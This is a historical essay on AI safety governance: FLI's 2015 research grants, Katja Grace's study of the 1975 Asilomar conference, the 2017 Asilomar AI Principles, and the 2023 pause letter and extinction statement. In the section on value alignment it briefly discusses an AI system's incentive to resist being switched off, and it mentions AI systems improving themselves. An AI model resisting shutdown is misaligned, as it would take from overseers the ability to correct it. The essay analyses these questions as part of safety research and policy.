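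"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" argued that a modest investment in safety research made sense if the chance of very powerful AI was more than negligible, just as a homeowner buys insurance against a fire that will probably never happen. The argument did not depend on when human-level AI would arrive. The paper recalled that in 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. The argument is persuasive because the investment is small, and it would take a higher estimate of the danger to justify an expensive halt to AI development.

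Critics still called the agenda "anti-AI", which its authors strongly disputed. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016) records that an American think tank called Musk and Hawking "fear-mongering luddites". Given such criticism, a proposal to restrict research would probably have attracted far fewer signatures. Scientists later wrote other research agendas, including the Singapore Consensus.

### Musk's gift and the 37 projects

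Musk had spoken at the meeting, and by 15 January he had pledged $10 million to the institute for a worldwide research programme. By his own account, the letter helped persuade him to give the money. Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) quotes him as saying, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". According to the Cambridge centre CSER (2015), most of the money was for technical research and the rest was for fields such as economics, law and policy.

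The institute planned to spend about $6 million in the first round. The Future of Life Institute (2015) reported that by the end of March it had about 300 applications, requesting about $100 million in total. Expert reviewers invited roughly the best quarter of the applicants to write full proposals. On 1 July, Tegmark (2015) announced in *And the winners are…* that 37 teams, about one in eight applicants, would share about $7 million over three years.

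The extra money, $1,186,000, came from Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker that had followed the competition closely and concluded that the institute would otherwise have to reject good proposals. Dario Amodei, who later became head of the AI company Anthropic, was one of the advisers who reviewed first-round applications for Open Philanthropy. The institute had to pay out Musk's money at $2 million a year for three years, but some teams wanted only one or two years of funding. Funding them from Musk's money alone would have left some that the institute could not spend in the later years. Open Philanthropy's money let it fund short projects and still use all of Musk's.

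The Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* listed $1.5 million for a joint Oxford–Cambridge research centre, the largest award it mentioned, and $136,000 for Heather Roff's study of how to keep AI weapons under "meaningful human control". Three teams, at Berkeley, Oxford and elsewhere, worked on systems that learn what people want by watching their behaviour. Manuela Veloso at Carnegie Mellon University worked on AI systems that explain their decisions. Benja Fallenstein at MIRI studied how to keep superintelligent systems aligned with human values, and Michael Webb at Stanford studied the economic effects of AI.

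The projects' results are harder to assess. The teams had to report to the institute every year, and *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) described a two-day workshop at which they discussed their progress. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) predicted that the joint grant would make the Future of Humanity Institute the largest research institute in the world working on smarter-than-human AI. Growth in the number of researchers is easier to measure than whether they made AI safer. Open Philanthropy did not expect to be able to judge the projects' success with confidence, because it mainly hoped for a larger field in the long run. It said the most significant risk of its grant was that the research might contribute nothing useful.

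### How much the meeting changed research

The best evidence that the meeting changed what researchers worked on is that the grants were new. Open Philanthropy called them the first explicitly intended to fund mainstream academic work on AI safety. Hundreds of teams applied at short notice, and Open Philanthropy considered the proposals strong overall.

Open Philanthropy thought it fairly likely that some of the projects would have received other funding, but was far from sure that most would. At least seven of the recipients, including Russell, Roff and Fallenstein, had attended the Puerto Rico meeting, and several had already worked on AI safety. Applying for a grant is also weak evidence that a researcher had changed their mind, since academics who need money can describe existing work in the language of a new programme.

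The grants also reached too few of the people who worked on deep learning, the method behind today's most capable systems. The institute limited overheads to 15 per cent and told finalists that requests below $100,000 stood a better chance. Some applicants wondered whether such small sums were worth a long proposal, and some strong teams from leading institutions dropped out between rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected that this was partly why deep learning was under-represented among the winners. The programme probably enlarged a small field, but it did less to bring safety work into deep learning, which was about to advance faster than the rest of AI research.

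Unlike the 1975 conference, the meeting did not restrict any research. The letter named nothing that researchers should avoid, so governments and funders had no restriction to turn into a rule. The institute also had less influence as a funder than NIH, which funded most recombinant DNA research and could withdraw its money. The institute offered a few million dollars for additional projects, which gave it no control over a university's other work or over Google and Facebook, which paid their own researchers.

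### Katja Grace's study of the 1975 conference

People who worried about AI were already citing the 1975 conference as proof that scientists could deal with a danger in advance. In the summer of 2015, MIRI published a study in which Grace examined whether "that basic story is true" and what lessons it might offer. Grace had attended the Puerto Rico meeting, and she announced in *New funding for AI Impacts* (2015) that her research project had received one of the grants.

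She drew on published histories and documents from the time, and interviewed two of the conference's organisers, Paul Berg and David Baltimore. She also spoke to George Church, a Harvard geneticist who had not attended but had worked in the field since about that time. To make the comparison useful, she asked Alexander Berger of the charity evaluator GiveWell why AI safety work looked unpromising to him. She drew six features from his answers and looked for each in the events of 1975.

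| Feature that makes success look unlikely | Recombinant DNA, 1975 | AI safety work, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| The danger is unlike earlier ones | Partly: new organisms, but familiar kinds of harm | More so |
| Few eminent scientists are concerned | No: leading biologists raised the alarm | Largely: AI researchers rarely led the effort |
| The danger is complicated to predict | Yes | Yes |
| The precautions are useless if the danger is not real | Mostly, apart from better laboratory safety | Mixed |
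| People cannot safely learn by trial and error | Largely | Largely |
| Work begins 15 years or more before the danger | No | Mostly |

The Puerto Rico letter had already weakened the contrast in the second row, since some of the most eminent people in AI had signed it. But signing a letter is a much smaller commitment than organising a moratorium, as Berg had done.

Grace found that the greatest difference was in timing. Baltimore told her that the participants had spent little time on dangers five or more years away, because they were busy with what was already possible. Church did not think they had worried much about risks decades ahead either. The biologists were deciding about experiments they could already do but had paused, so their example is little evidence that scientists will restrain themselves over a danger they expect in fifteen years.

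Grace also could not show that the precautions would have prevented a disaster, because the feared hazards barely existed. She gave the example of organisms that escape from a laboratory about once a month. Better procedures that halve the chance of an escape would halve the harm if the organisms cause a brief stomach ache, but if a single escape would destroy civilisation, they would only delay the end by about a month. Many people at MIRI feared that AI could cause the second kind of catastrophe, against which a moderate improvement in safety would help very little.

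Her account shows some weaknesses in how the biologists reached their decisions. Scientists tended to think that their own experiments were safe and other people's were risky. Even Robert Pollack, who had first phoned Berg in alarm, admitted that he would probably have explained away his concerns if his own work had been at stake. Stanley Cohen recalled that people at the conference who disagreed were afraid to say so.

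MIRI warned that nobody had independently checked the study's conclusions, and Grace called many of her judgements subjective. Two of her main sources were describing their own conference. But she reported plainly where Asilomar fell short as a precedent, even though a researcher in her position might have preferred a more encouraging one. The basic story of Asilomar's success was largely sound, but the danger it addressed was immediate and turned out to be slight.

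The 1975 agreement also depended on conditions that AI researchers in 2015 mostly lacked. Berg advised publicly funded scientists to find common cause with the public before commercial interests became involved. In AI, those interests were already involved by the time of the Puerto Rico meeting, which Google executives and DeepMind's founders attended. The astronomer Martin Rees, a co-founder of the Cambridge centre, thought agreement had been easier in 1975 because the field was small and competition less intense.

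## The 2017 Asilomar AI Principles

In January 2017, the Future of Life Institute held a second conference at the centre in Pacific Grove where the biologists had met in 1975. The participants agreed on 23 principles for AI. The Puerto Rico letter had asked only for more research, while the principles also described how developers should behave and what kinds of AI system they should build.

### Drafting by survey

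According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers began by reviewing reports on the opportunities and dangers of AI, compiling a long list of views on how to manage the technology, and looking for overlaps. In Conn's *Patrick Lin Interview* (2017), Lin, a philosopher who attended the conference and signed the principles, called them something like a "meta-analysis" of earlier lists, such as those from Stanford, the White House and the engineers' association IEEE. He supported them partly because they were not another list written from scratch.

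Before the conference, the organisers surveyed the people they had invited and revised the draft list of principles heavily in response. At the conference, small groups discussed the principles and wrote detailed comments. They added several principles, improved others, and in some cases produced competing versions of the same one. The organisers then surveyed all the attendees on every version and kept a principle only if at least 90 per cent of them supported it.

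One participant, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, found the exercise comic. His *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017) describes most of the drafts as "generic platitudes" that a roomful of brilliant people debated over lunch. Some rolled their eyes, while others became emotionally invested. A Harvard philosophy professor calmly led the blogger's table to an agreed answer, but the blogger's girlfriend told him that other tables "did everything short of come to blows".

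A 90 per cent threshold gives a small minority a veto. In a group of 150, for example, 16 people could block a sentence that the other 134 wanted. The surest way to get a principle through was to remove whatever those 16 disliked. The institute's account includes no examples of rejected wording, so the threshold's effect on the text can only be inferred, but the final wording is consistent with it. Under the principles, AI systems should be verifiably safe "where applicable and feasible", and the use of personal data must not "unreasonably" curtail people's liberty. The institute had called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons in 2015, but the principles state only that an arms race in lethal ones "should be avoided".

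The principle on catastrophic risks is vague enough that two signatories could accept it and disagree completely about what to spend. Under it, developers should plan for such risks with efforts "commensurate with their expected impact". Lin agreed with this in general but wondered what "commensurate" meant. It could refer to the probability of a disaster, to the damage, or to the two multiplied together. In the last case, a large enough catastrophe can justify almost any expense, even at odds of 0.000001 per cent.

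The participants in 2017 mostly responded to disagreement by wording the principles more generally, whereas those in 1975 had responded by adopting stricter precautions that a laboratory could follow.

### From research funding to superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) sorts the 23 principles into three groups. The first five cover research, including its goal, its funding, and relations between researchers and policymakers. The next thirteen cover ethics and values, from privacy and shared prosperity to human control and weapons. The last five cover longer-term issues. The agenda was much wider than that of the 1975 conference, whose organisers had kept to laboratory safety.

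The principles covered many subjects, but not always thoroughly. Two of them deal with explaining what AI systems do. Under one, people should be able to find out why a system caused harm; under the other, a system involved in a court's decision should give reasons that a competent person can check. Hibbard (2017) objected in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* that this was much too narrow. He argued that many actions of advanced systems will be too complex and subtle for people to notice, so the public also needs to know what the systems are for and how they work. Compliance with a duty to disclose a system's purpose would have been easier to check than compliance with most of the principles the conference adopted.

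Other principles described goals that no one yet knew how to reach, whereas biologists in 1975 could adopt precautions such as wearing gloves immediately. Under the value alignment principle, designers should be able to assure that a highly autonomous system's goals match human values. Researchers at the conference were excited about inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers people's goals from their behaviour. A related idea was to have the program treat its rewards as evidence of what people want, rather than as the thing to maximise. It would then have less reason to resist being switched off, since the person switching it off might understand human values better than it does. Slate Star Codex reported that the technical people thought this was possible but would require rethinking reinforcement learning from the ground up.

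Four of the principles matter most for comparing the document with what companies later did.

**Race avoidance** (principle 5) reads: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." It is easily confused with principle 18, on an AI arms race, but the Future of Life Institute (2017) explained that principle 18 covers only lethal autonomous weapons, while race avoidance is about companies. The worry was that two teams might be equally close to superintelligence, with an enormous advantage for the first to finish. A team that stops to test its system may lose to one that does not, so both are likely to skip the tests, even if both would prefer that everyone tested. Race avoidance is the only one of the 23 principles that calls for competitors to act together, but it does not specify which safety standards they should keep or how one team could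 check whether another was keeping them.

**Capability caution** (principle 19) is that, since there is no consensus, people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. Two signatories read it in nearly opposite ways. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville thought researchers should assume AI will become as capable as possible and prepare for that, as cryptographers prepare for the worst case. Dan Weld of the University of Washington agreed with the sentence as a scientist but was bothered that it seemed to imply superhuman AI might arrive very soon. He was much more worried about lost jobs and about terrorists using AI. Both could sign because the principle is a statement about uncertainty, and neither had to change his research to comply with it.

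**Recursive self-improvement** (principle 22) is one of only three of the 23 principles that contain the word "must". It requires "strict safety and control measures" for systems designed to improve or copy themselves in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or number. The participants did not agree that this would happen. At the workshop before the main conference, according to Conn's listing of the programme, one panel debated whether self-improvement would bring a fast takeoff, a slow one or none. Sceptics could still support strict measures for systems they never expected to see. The principle does not specify the measures or who decides whether they are strict enough, and it covers only systems "designed to" improve or copy themselves.

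Under **Common good** (principle 23), developers should build superintelligence only in the service of "widely shared ethical ideals" and for all humanity, rather than for one state or organisation. Taken literally, this would forbid a company from building superintelligence mainly for its shareholders. Lin called it perhaps the most ambitious principle, but noted that everyone will say their own ethics are the best. Companies are unlikely to say they are working against the common good, so the principle excludes very little until someone has the authority to judge developers' claims.

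### Signatories and the example of 1975

The institute's page lists 5,720 signatures. An older tally on the same page gives 1,200 AI and robotics researchers and 2,342 others. The signatories include Yoshua Bengio; Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind; Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI in 2015; and Guruduth Banavar, a vice-president of IBM. In 2018 the institute said that research leaders at Google Brain, Facebook, Apple and OpenAI had also endorsed the principles.

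Sam Altman, Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, all then at OpenAI, attended the conference, as did Larry Page of Google and Shane Legg of DeepMind. Several of them went on to lead frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Attending did not commit anyone to the text, but these people could not later claim to be unaware of the argument about racing.

The organisers chose a location that invited comparison with 1975, and journalists quickly made the connection. GeekWire reported that the conference was held in the same place as the famous meeting on the limits of biotechnology. The organisers also adopted the general idea from 1975 that experts should agree on how to handle their field's dangers before the worst of them arrive. Katja Grace, whose study had shown how much the two cases differed, took part.

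The 2017 principles left out most of what had made the 1975 agreement work. There was no moratorium to end, no classification of projects by risk, and no funding agency waiting for a draft. As in Puerto Rico, company researchers sat on the organising committee, this time from Google, Microsoft and IBM. The organisers again asked participants to keep one another's remarks confidential, but later posted videos of talks with the speakers' permission.

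In April 2026, more than 100 experts met at the same centre to discuss AI in nuclear and biological security. *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) sets out the resulting principles, which the conference secretariat adopted on the basis of the discussions. These principles did not have to meet the 90 per cent threshold used in 2017, so they are weaker evidence of what the experts themselves accept.

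The 2017 meeting may have mattered more for making AI safety research respectable. Slate Star Codex called it partly a "coming-out party" for the field. One speaker told of a postdoctoral researcher who hid his work on the subject from his professor, then learned that the professor was secretly studying it too. Prestigious people at the conference called for an end to this taboo, and the audience applauded. The blogger thought the event had made everyone believe that everyone else valued the research, in a way "not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed". This is only an impression, but a vague statement can change behaviour in this way, because a young researcher may choose a topic more freely once famous people have endorsed it.

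### Adoption, and texts that merely look similar

California gave the principles their clearest official recognition. On 30 August 2018, its legislature adopted ACR 215, a resolution by Assembly member Kevin Kiley that expressed support for the 23 principles by name. The resolution is evidence of the principles' influence, but that influence is weak because a concurrent resolution states the legislature's opinion and does not bind developers.

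Five years later, lawmakers tried to make the same statement again. The California Legislature's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), introduced as ACR 96, described the principles as guiding values for AI development and public policy. It had 70 sponsors, 52 of them Democrats, and had gone to a judiciary committee by 23 August 2023. The legislature's lawyers marked it as not needing review by a fiscal committee, as would be expected for a measure that requires no inspection or enforcement. An analysis for the California Assembly cited the fears of extinction then in the news but presented the principles as a way to encourage AI tools that improve people's lives.

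OpenAI's Charter, published in April 2018, is more specific. In it, OpenAI said it would "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI gave this pledge because it was concerned that the late stages of AGI development might become a race without time for adequate safety precautions. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

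This promise goes well beyond the race avoidance principle because it commits OpenAI to stopping under a roughly defined condition. But OpenAI decides whether a rival is safety-conscious, has acceptable values, and is likely enough to succeed, and no outsider can require OpenAI to act on its decision. There is no public sign that OpenAI has ever invoked the clause, though several of its rivals have described themselves as careful about safety.

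The 2017 conference plausibly influenced OpenAI's Charter, but the link is undocumented. Altman, Sutskever and Amodei all attended, and the Charter and the principles express the same concern about racing. However, the Charter does not mention the principles, and OpenAI's leaders had worried about a race before the conference.

The same caution applies to the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which 42 countries adopted in May 2019. Under these, AI systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their lifecycle; under the 2017 principles, they should be "safe and secure throughout their operational lifetime". Both texts also cover human rights, explanation and responsibility. But similar phrases were common by then. Green (2021), in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, cites one analysis of 36 prominent AI principles documents, in which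 the number published rose from 2 in 2014 to 16 in 2018, and another that found 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines by 2019. Since the organisers of the 2017 conference had compiled their list from earlier reports, a later text may resemble it simply because both drew on the same material.

The OECD's omission of racing between companies, recursive self-improvement and superintelligence is more informative, since these subjects set the 2017 list apart from the others. By contrast, the G20 governments openly said that they had drawn the AI principles they adopted in June 2019 from the OECD's. The institute calls its principles among the most influential of their kind, but evidence of their influence as direct as the G20's acknowledgement exists mainly for California's resolution.

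### Race avoidance put to the test

The companies whose leaders attended or signed have cooperated on safety to some extent. In 2016, Amazon, Facebook, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI to develop good practices. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for dangerous behaviour and published the results. This is close to what the race avoidance principle describes, because each company let a direct competitor look for faults in its products.

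They have also raced, for a reason Musk gave in 2017, the year he signed. *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (Conn, 2017) quotes him as saying that companies "kind of have to race", because a competitor will crush any company that does not. In 2023 he founded another AI company, xAI. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests of new models from months to days, according to people familiar with the tests. The same month, OpenAI revised its safety framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities it tests for, so that it could relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI attached conditions, including a public acknowledgement, but it was still planning for a race in which the least careful developer could lower the standard for the others.

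In 2017, Susan Craw, a professor of AI, told Conn that the principle would be hard to police except by people accepting it. Lin thought that cooperation required a common culture, which AI lacked because its researchers came from so many fields and needed no licence or set training. The participants were mostly Americans and Europeans, and Slate Star Codex reported that they realised they had few contacts among Chinese and Russian researchers, whom they would need to defuse an international race.

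By 2026 many people inside the companies had concluded that voluntary cooperation was not enough. In July, Fortune (2026) reported, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. Amodei signed it for Anthropic's leadership, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta for their companies. Anca Dragan, Google DeepMind's head of AI safety, also signed it, having signed the 2017 principles as an assistant professor at Berkeley. The request suggests that the companies had no working agreement against cutting corners, but the list of names suggests that the concern behind principle 5 had lasted through nine years of competition and spread to people with the power to act on it.

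### Recursive self-improvement put to the test

In 2017, panels discussed the prospect of AI systems doing AI research. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which Gemini, the company's family of language models, proposes changes to code and an automatic test keeps the ones that work best. AlphaEvolve sped up one part of the software used to train Gemini by 23 per cent, which cut the models' total training time by about 1 per cent. The gain was small, but an AI system had sped up the training of its own successors, at a company whose head had signed principle 22. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it aimed to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

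Whether the principle covers these projects depends on how one reads "designed to". DeepMind built AlphaEvolve to find better algorithms for many purposes, including chip design and mathematics, and could say that it never designed the system to improve itself. A company that gives its engineers a coding assistant could say the same, even if the assistant writes much of the code for the next model. An automated AI researcher is harder to exempt because its purpose is to improve AI.

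Companies have taken some measures of the kind principle 22 calls for. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all list automated AI research in their safety frameworks as a capability to watch, but each company sets its own threshold and judges whether a model has crossed it. OpenAI also paused some of its training in 2026, though it did so in response to incidents involving its agents, not because it had reached a limit agreed in advance. The Asilomar participants never defined the word "strict" in the principle, so nobody can say whether these measures meet it.

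Signatories' companies do treat AI self-improvement as something that needs controls, which is consistent with the principle. But they have also made self-improvement a goal, and there is no evidence that the principle caused any of them to postpone a project.

### Whether codes of ethics change decisions

A statement might instead influence the many small decisions that engineers make every day. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested that possibility in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018). The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest professional society in computing, publishes a code of ethics for its members. The researchers gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short stories about ethical problems in software work and asked what they would do. They told some participants to consider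 the ACM code and observed no effect on their answers compared with those of a control group.

The result is discouraging for anyone who expects a published code to work by itself, but the experiment was narrow. Participants answered questions about hypothetical situations, with no manager pressing them to ship a product and no penalty for a bad choice. With 168 people, the experiment could have missed a small effect. It also tested a single reminder of a code, not years of training in a profession that takes its code seriously. The code it used was not the 2017 principles, which are aimed more at companies than at individual programmers.

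Evidence from companies suggests that the effect of ethics principles depends on the power to enforce them rather than on their wording. Green reports that corporate ethics boards generally lacked the authority to veto projects, and that the professional societies could not meaningfully punish members who broke their codes. Engineers who protested often resigned or were replaced while the project went on. He found that the most notable improvements came from collective action by activists, employees, journalists and scholars.

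Google's experience with weapons illustrates both halves of his argument. In 2018 thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the US Department of Defense analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract, and in June it published its own AI principles, which ruled out weapons. This code did name a specific act, but the pressure came from the staff. Because Google had written the rule for itself, it could also remove it, and did so in February 2025. In a post explaining the change, Hassabis and a colleague cited global competition for leadership in AI.

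Critics also make a stronger charge, that ethical principles, besides being weak, are useful to companies that want to avoid regulation. Green calls this "ethics-washing". A company adopts the language of ethics, which defuses criticism and makes new laws look less urgent, then carries on much as before. He adds that broad principles hide disagreement about what words such as fairness require, and steer debate towards how to build a technology well and away from whether to build it. The 2017 principles fit part of this description. Their signatories agreed on a list that almost no one could oppose, several of them ran or advised the companies concerned, and the first principle assumes that researchers will go on creating intelligence of some kind.

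However, fitting the description does not prove that the principles forestalled regulation. Proof would require a case in which a legislature was ready to pass a law and held back because of them. California's resolution does not qualify, because there is no sign that it replaced a stricter bill.

Defenders reply that shared norms have to come before rules, since lawmakers can hardly write standards for a field that has not discussed what it wants. Lin told Gizmodo, in a remark reproduced in Stanford CIS's *These 23 Principles Could Help Us Avoid an AI Apocalypse*, that the 2017 conference was a standard-setting exercise in a field with "no cohesive identity". He thought norms could influence people without any law, but warned that principles would give poor protection if they were the main defence. The organisers made modest claims for the principles, which the Future of Life Institute's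 *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017) offered as material for discussion and "aspirational goals". Law is not a simple alternative either. In *Technology Ethics in Action*, Green and Pham (2021) introduce an article by Salomé Viljoen, which argues that law is as contested as ethics and that existing law helped to create the problems.

The history of recombinant DNA supports the defenders on the order of events, because the scientists' 1974 letter came before the NIH Guidelines. But the biologists had asked NIH for rules. The 2017 participants called for a "constructive and healthy exchange" with policymakers, and they did not ask a government to regulate AI companies in any of the 23 principles.

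## The pause letter and the extinction statement of 2023

The Future of Life Institute first asked companies to stop particular work in March 2023, which neither the Puerto Rico letter nor the 2017 principles had done. OpenAI had recently released GPT-4, the successor to the language model behind its ChatGPT chatbot. The institute's letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), called on all AI laboratories to pause training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Two months later, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement about human extinction with no specific request. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed this statement but not the pause letter.

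### A six-month halt to the largest training runs

The institute complained that nobody was planning for advanced AI with the care that the 2017 principles had called for. It said laboratories were instead in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that not even their makers could understand or reliably control. It also quoted OpenAI's statement from February that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and replied, "That point is now."

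During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The protocols were to ensure that any system meeting them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The pause had to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers. If the developers could not arrange it quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. The pause did not cover AI research in general. The institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it also did not cover systems already on the market.

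The institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several nonprofits. Other signatories saw it only when asked to sign, so they could not bargain over the wording as participants had in 2017. The letter could therefore make a specific demand, though the institute soon conceded that some signatories did not fully agree with it. The institute also admitted that people had maliciously added false names before the official release. By 5 May, 27,565 people had signed, and the total later passed 31,000. The signatories included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, three DeepMind research scientists, and Emad Mostaque, who ran the AI company Stability AI.

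### Compared with the letter of 1974

When asked whether there was a precedent, the institute cited the 1975 Asilomar conference. It credited the scientists and government experts there with prohibiting some experiments and designing rules for the others, but did not mention NIH's part in making the rules binding. The July 1974 letter is a closer precedent because it also asked for a temporary halt.

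| | Letter of July 1974 | Letter of March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked | Eleven scientists, for a committee of the National Academy of Sciences | The Future of Life Institute and tens of thousands of signatories |
| Whom they asked | Scientists throughout the world, themselves included | All AI laboratories; in practice, a few companies |
| Which work | Two defined types of experiment | Training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 |
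| For how long | Until someone had evaluated the hazards or found a way to contain them; in the event, about seven months | At least six months |
| What would follow | An international meeting early in 1975 | Shared safety protocols, with nobody named to convene the authors |
| Who complied | Everyone, as far as anyone knows | No frontier developer announced a pause |

Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who signed the 1974 letter, asked for restraint in using a technique they had developed. Few of the 2023 signatories could have trained a rival to GPT-4, so their promises would have stopped very little. Musk was an exception because he had xAI.

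The institute's request was much more specific than anything in the 2017 principles but harder to apply than the 1974 letter. Biologists could tell in advance whether an experiment fell under the halt, whereas a developer finds out how capable a model is only by training it. The institute suggested using training computation as a proxy for capability and halting runs above some threshold. It did not propose a number, and OpenAI had not published the figure for GPT-4, so a rival could not have known what the threshold was.

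Biologists had accepted a slightly longer halt than the six months proposed in 2023, so length was not the obstacle. But the biologists knew that a meeting would review their halt. The 2023 letter also set a much higher standard of proof. The 1975 conference had asked only for precautions that matched the estimated risk, whereas the institute did not scale precautions to risk. If developers had taken the letter's standard literally, they might not have been able to resume after six months.

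The 2023 letter also opened with the kind of social questions that the organisers of the 1975 conference had left out: propaganda, the loss of fulfilling jobs, and machines that might replace humanity. According to an essay excerpted in the Genetic Literacy Project's *In 1974, genetic engineers called for a moratorium on potentially dangerous technology*, a fairly specific concern became a proxy for political, social and even spiritual worries in both debates. In 1974 this happened against the scientists' wishes, but in 2023 the institute raised the wider worries itself.

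### What the companies said and did

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gave the fullest early reply, in a podcast interview. He liked the spirit of the letter but did not see how companies could carry it out. The interviewer asked why he could not simply email his engineers and tell them to pause. *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development* (Mollman, 2023) quotes his answer: "But if others aren't doing that, so what does that mean?" He thought a pause could not work without governments. The letter had called for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies failed to agree, but Pichai asked only for regulation.

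Google went against the letter's request. In May 2023 it announced that it was training a new model, Gemini, and in December it said the largest version did better than GPT-4 on most tests.

OpenAI's position was more ambiguous. At an event in April, its chief executive, Sam Altman, complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", as SiliconANGLE (2023) reported. He said an earlier draft had wrongly claimed that OpenAI was training GPT-5, which it would not do "for some time". Business Insider quoted him agreeing with parts of the letter's thrust and noting that OpenAI had studied GPT-4 for more than six months before releasing it. But according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman*, he also said the company was building other things on top of GPT-4, with safety issues that the letter had left out.

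If Altman was right, OpenAI could have promised a halt with little disruption, at least at first, because it was not doing the work in question, but it made no such promise. Any delay in training GPT-5 is also poor evidence that the letter had an effect, since Altman said the company had already planned it.

Microsoft declined to comment. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic did not sign, and Hassabis objected strongly. He argued that a long moratorium could make matters worse because chips and data centres would keep improving. When the moratorium ended, many more people would have the computing power to build dangerous systems, and the few leading developers, who at least knew one another, would have lost their lead. He used the example of a ten-year halt, and his argument is weaker against a six-month one.

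The most common objection was that other countries would keep developing AI. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, said a pause would "simply benefit China", as Fortune (2023) reported. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google that spring to warn about AI, rejected the pause for much the same reason. The institute replied that six months was too short for anyone to catch up. Its president, Max Tegmark, also called the problem "overhyped" and argued that China had restrained its technology companies more than the United States had. A company that secretly trained a model during a pause could have sold it afterwards, whereas biologists had little to gain by secretly breaking the 1974 moratorium.

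Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. He wanted governments to shut down frontier development altogether.

The people behind the letter had not expected the companies to comply. Musk said in June that he "didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause" (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk 'didn't think anyone would actually agree' to A.I. pause*). Tegmark told Albergotti (2023, *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*) that he had never expected an immediate pause either. He mainly wanted people to feel safe discussing whether to slow down, because many feared being called Luddites. He also told The Guardian (2023) that many corporate leaders privately wanted a pause but were trapped in a race, so that "no company can pause alone". Tegmark did not name these leaders, but Pichai's answer about the email is consistent with his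 account.

Tegmark could call the letter a success by these standards, and in September he cited the Senate hearings and Britain's planned safety summit. Other signatories judged it by what the companies had done. In the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023), the psychologist Gary Marcus complained of "a lot of talk, and lots of photo opportunities, but not enough action". He noted that no new laws had passed and no major company had committed to disclosing its training data. The institute's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, said that the companies acknowledged that a pause might be needed but would not or could not say when or how they might slow down.

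### One sentence about extinction

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a 22-word statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a par with other dangers to society such as pandemics and nuclear war.

More than 350 people had signed the extinction statement when it was published. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton and Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists; Altman, Hassabis and Amodei; executives from Microsoft; professors at Chinese universities; and a former president of Estonia. No leader from Meta signed. The center confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, and so avoided the false names that had embarrassed the Future of Life Institute.

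The center kept the statement short so that people who disagreed about details could sign it together. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, gave this explanation to the New York Times, according to HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter*. He also described the statement as a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their fears only in private. According to a short preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and the statement aimed to "open up discussion".

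Almost any second sentence in the extinction statement would have reduced the number of people willing to sign it. Hassabis later said that he had thought hard before signing and would have liked an extra sentence on AI's benefits. Others might have objected to that sentence, or to one about a pause, which Bengio had supported and Hinton had not. Hassabis signed because he wanted credible people to contradict the view that there was nothing to worry about, which he associated with Meta's Yann LeCun.

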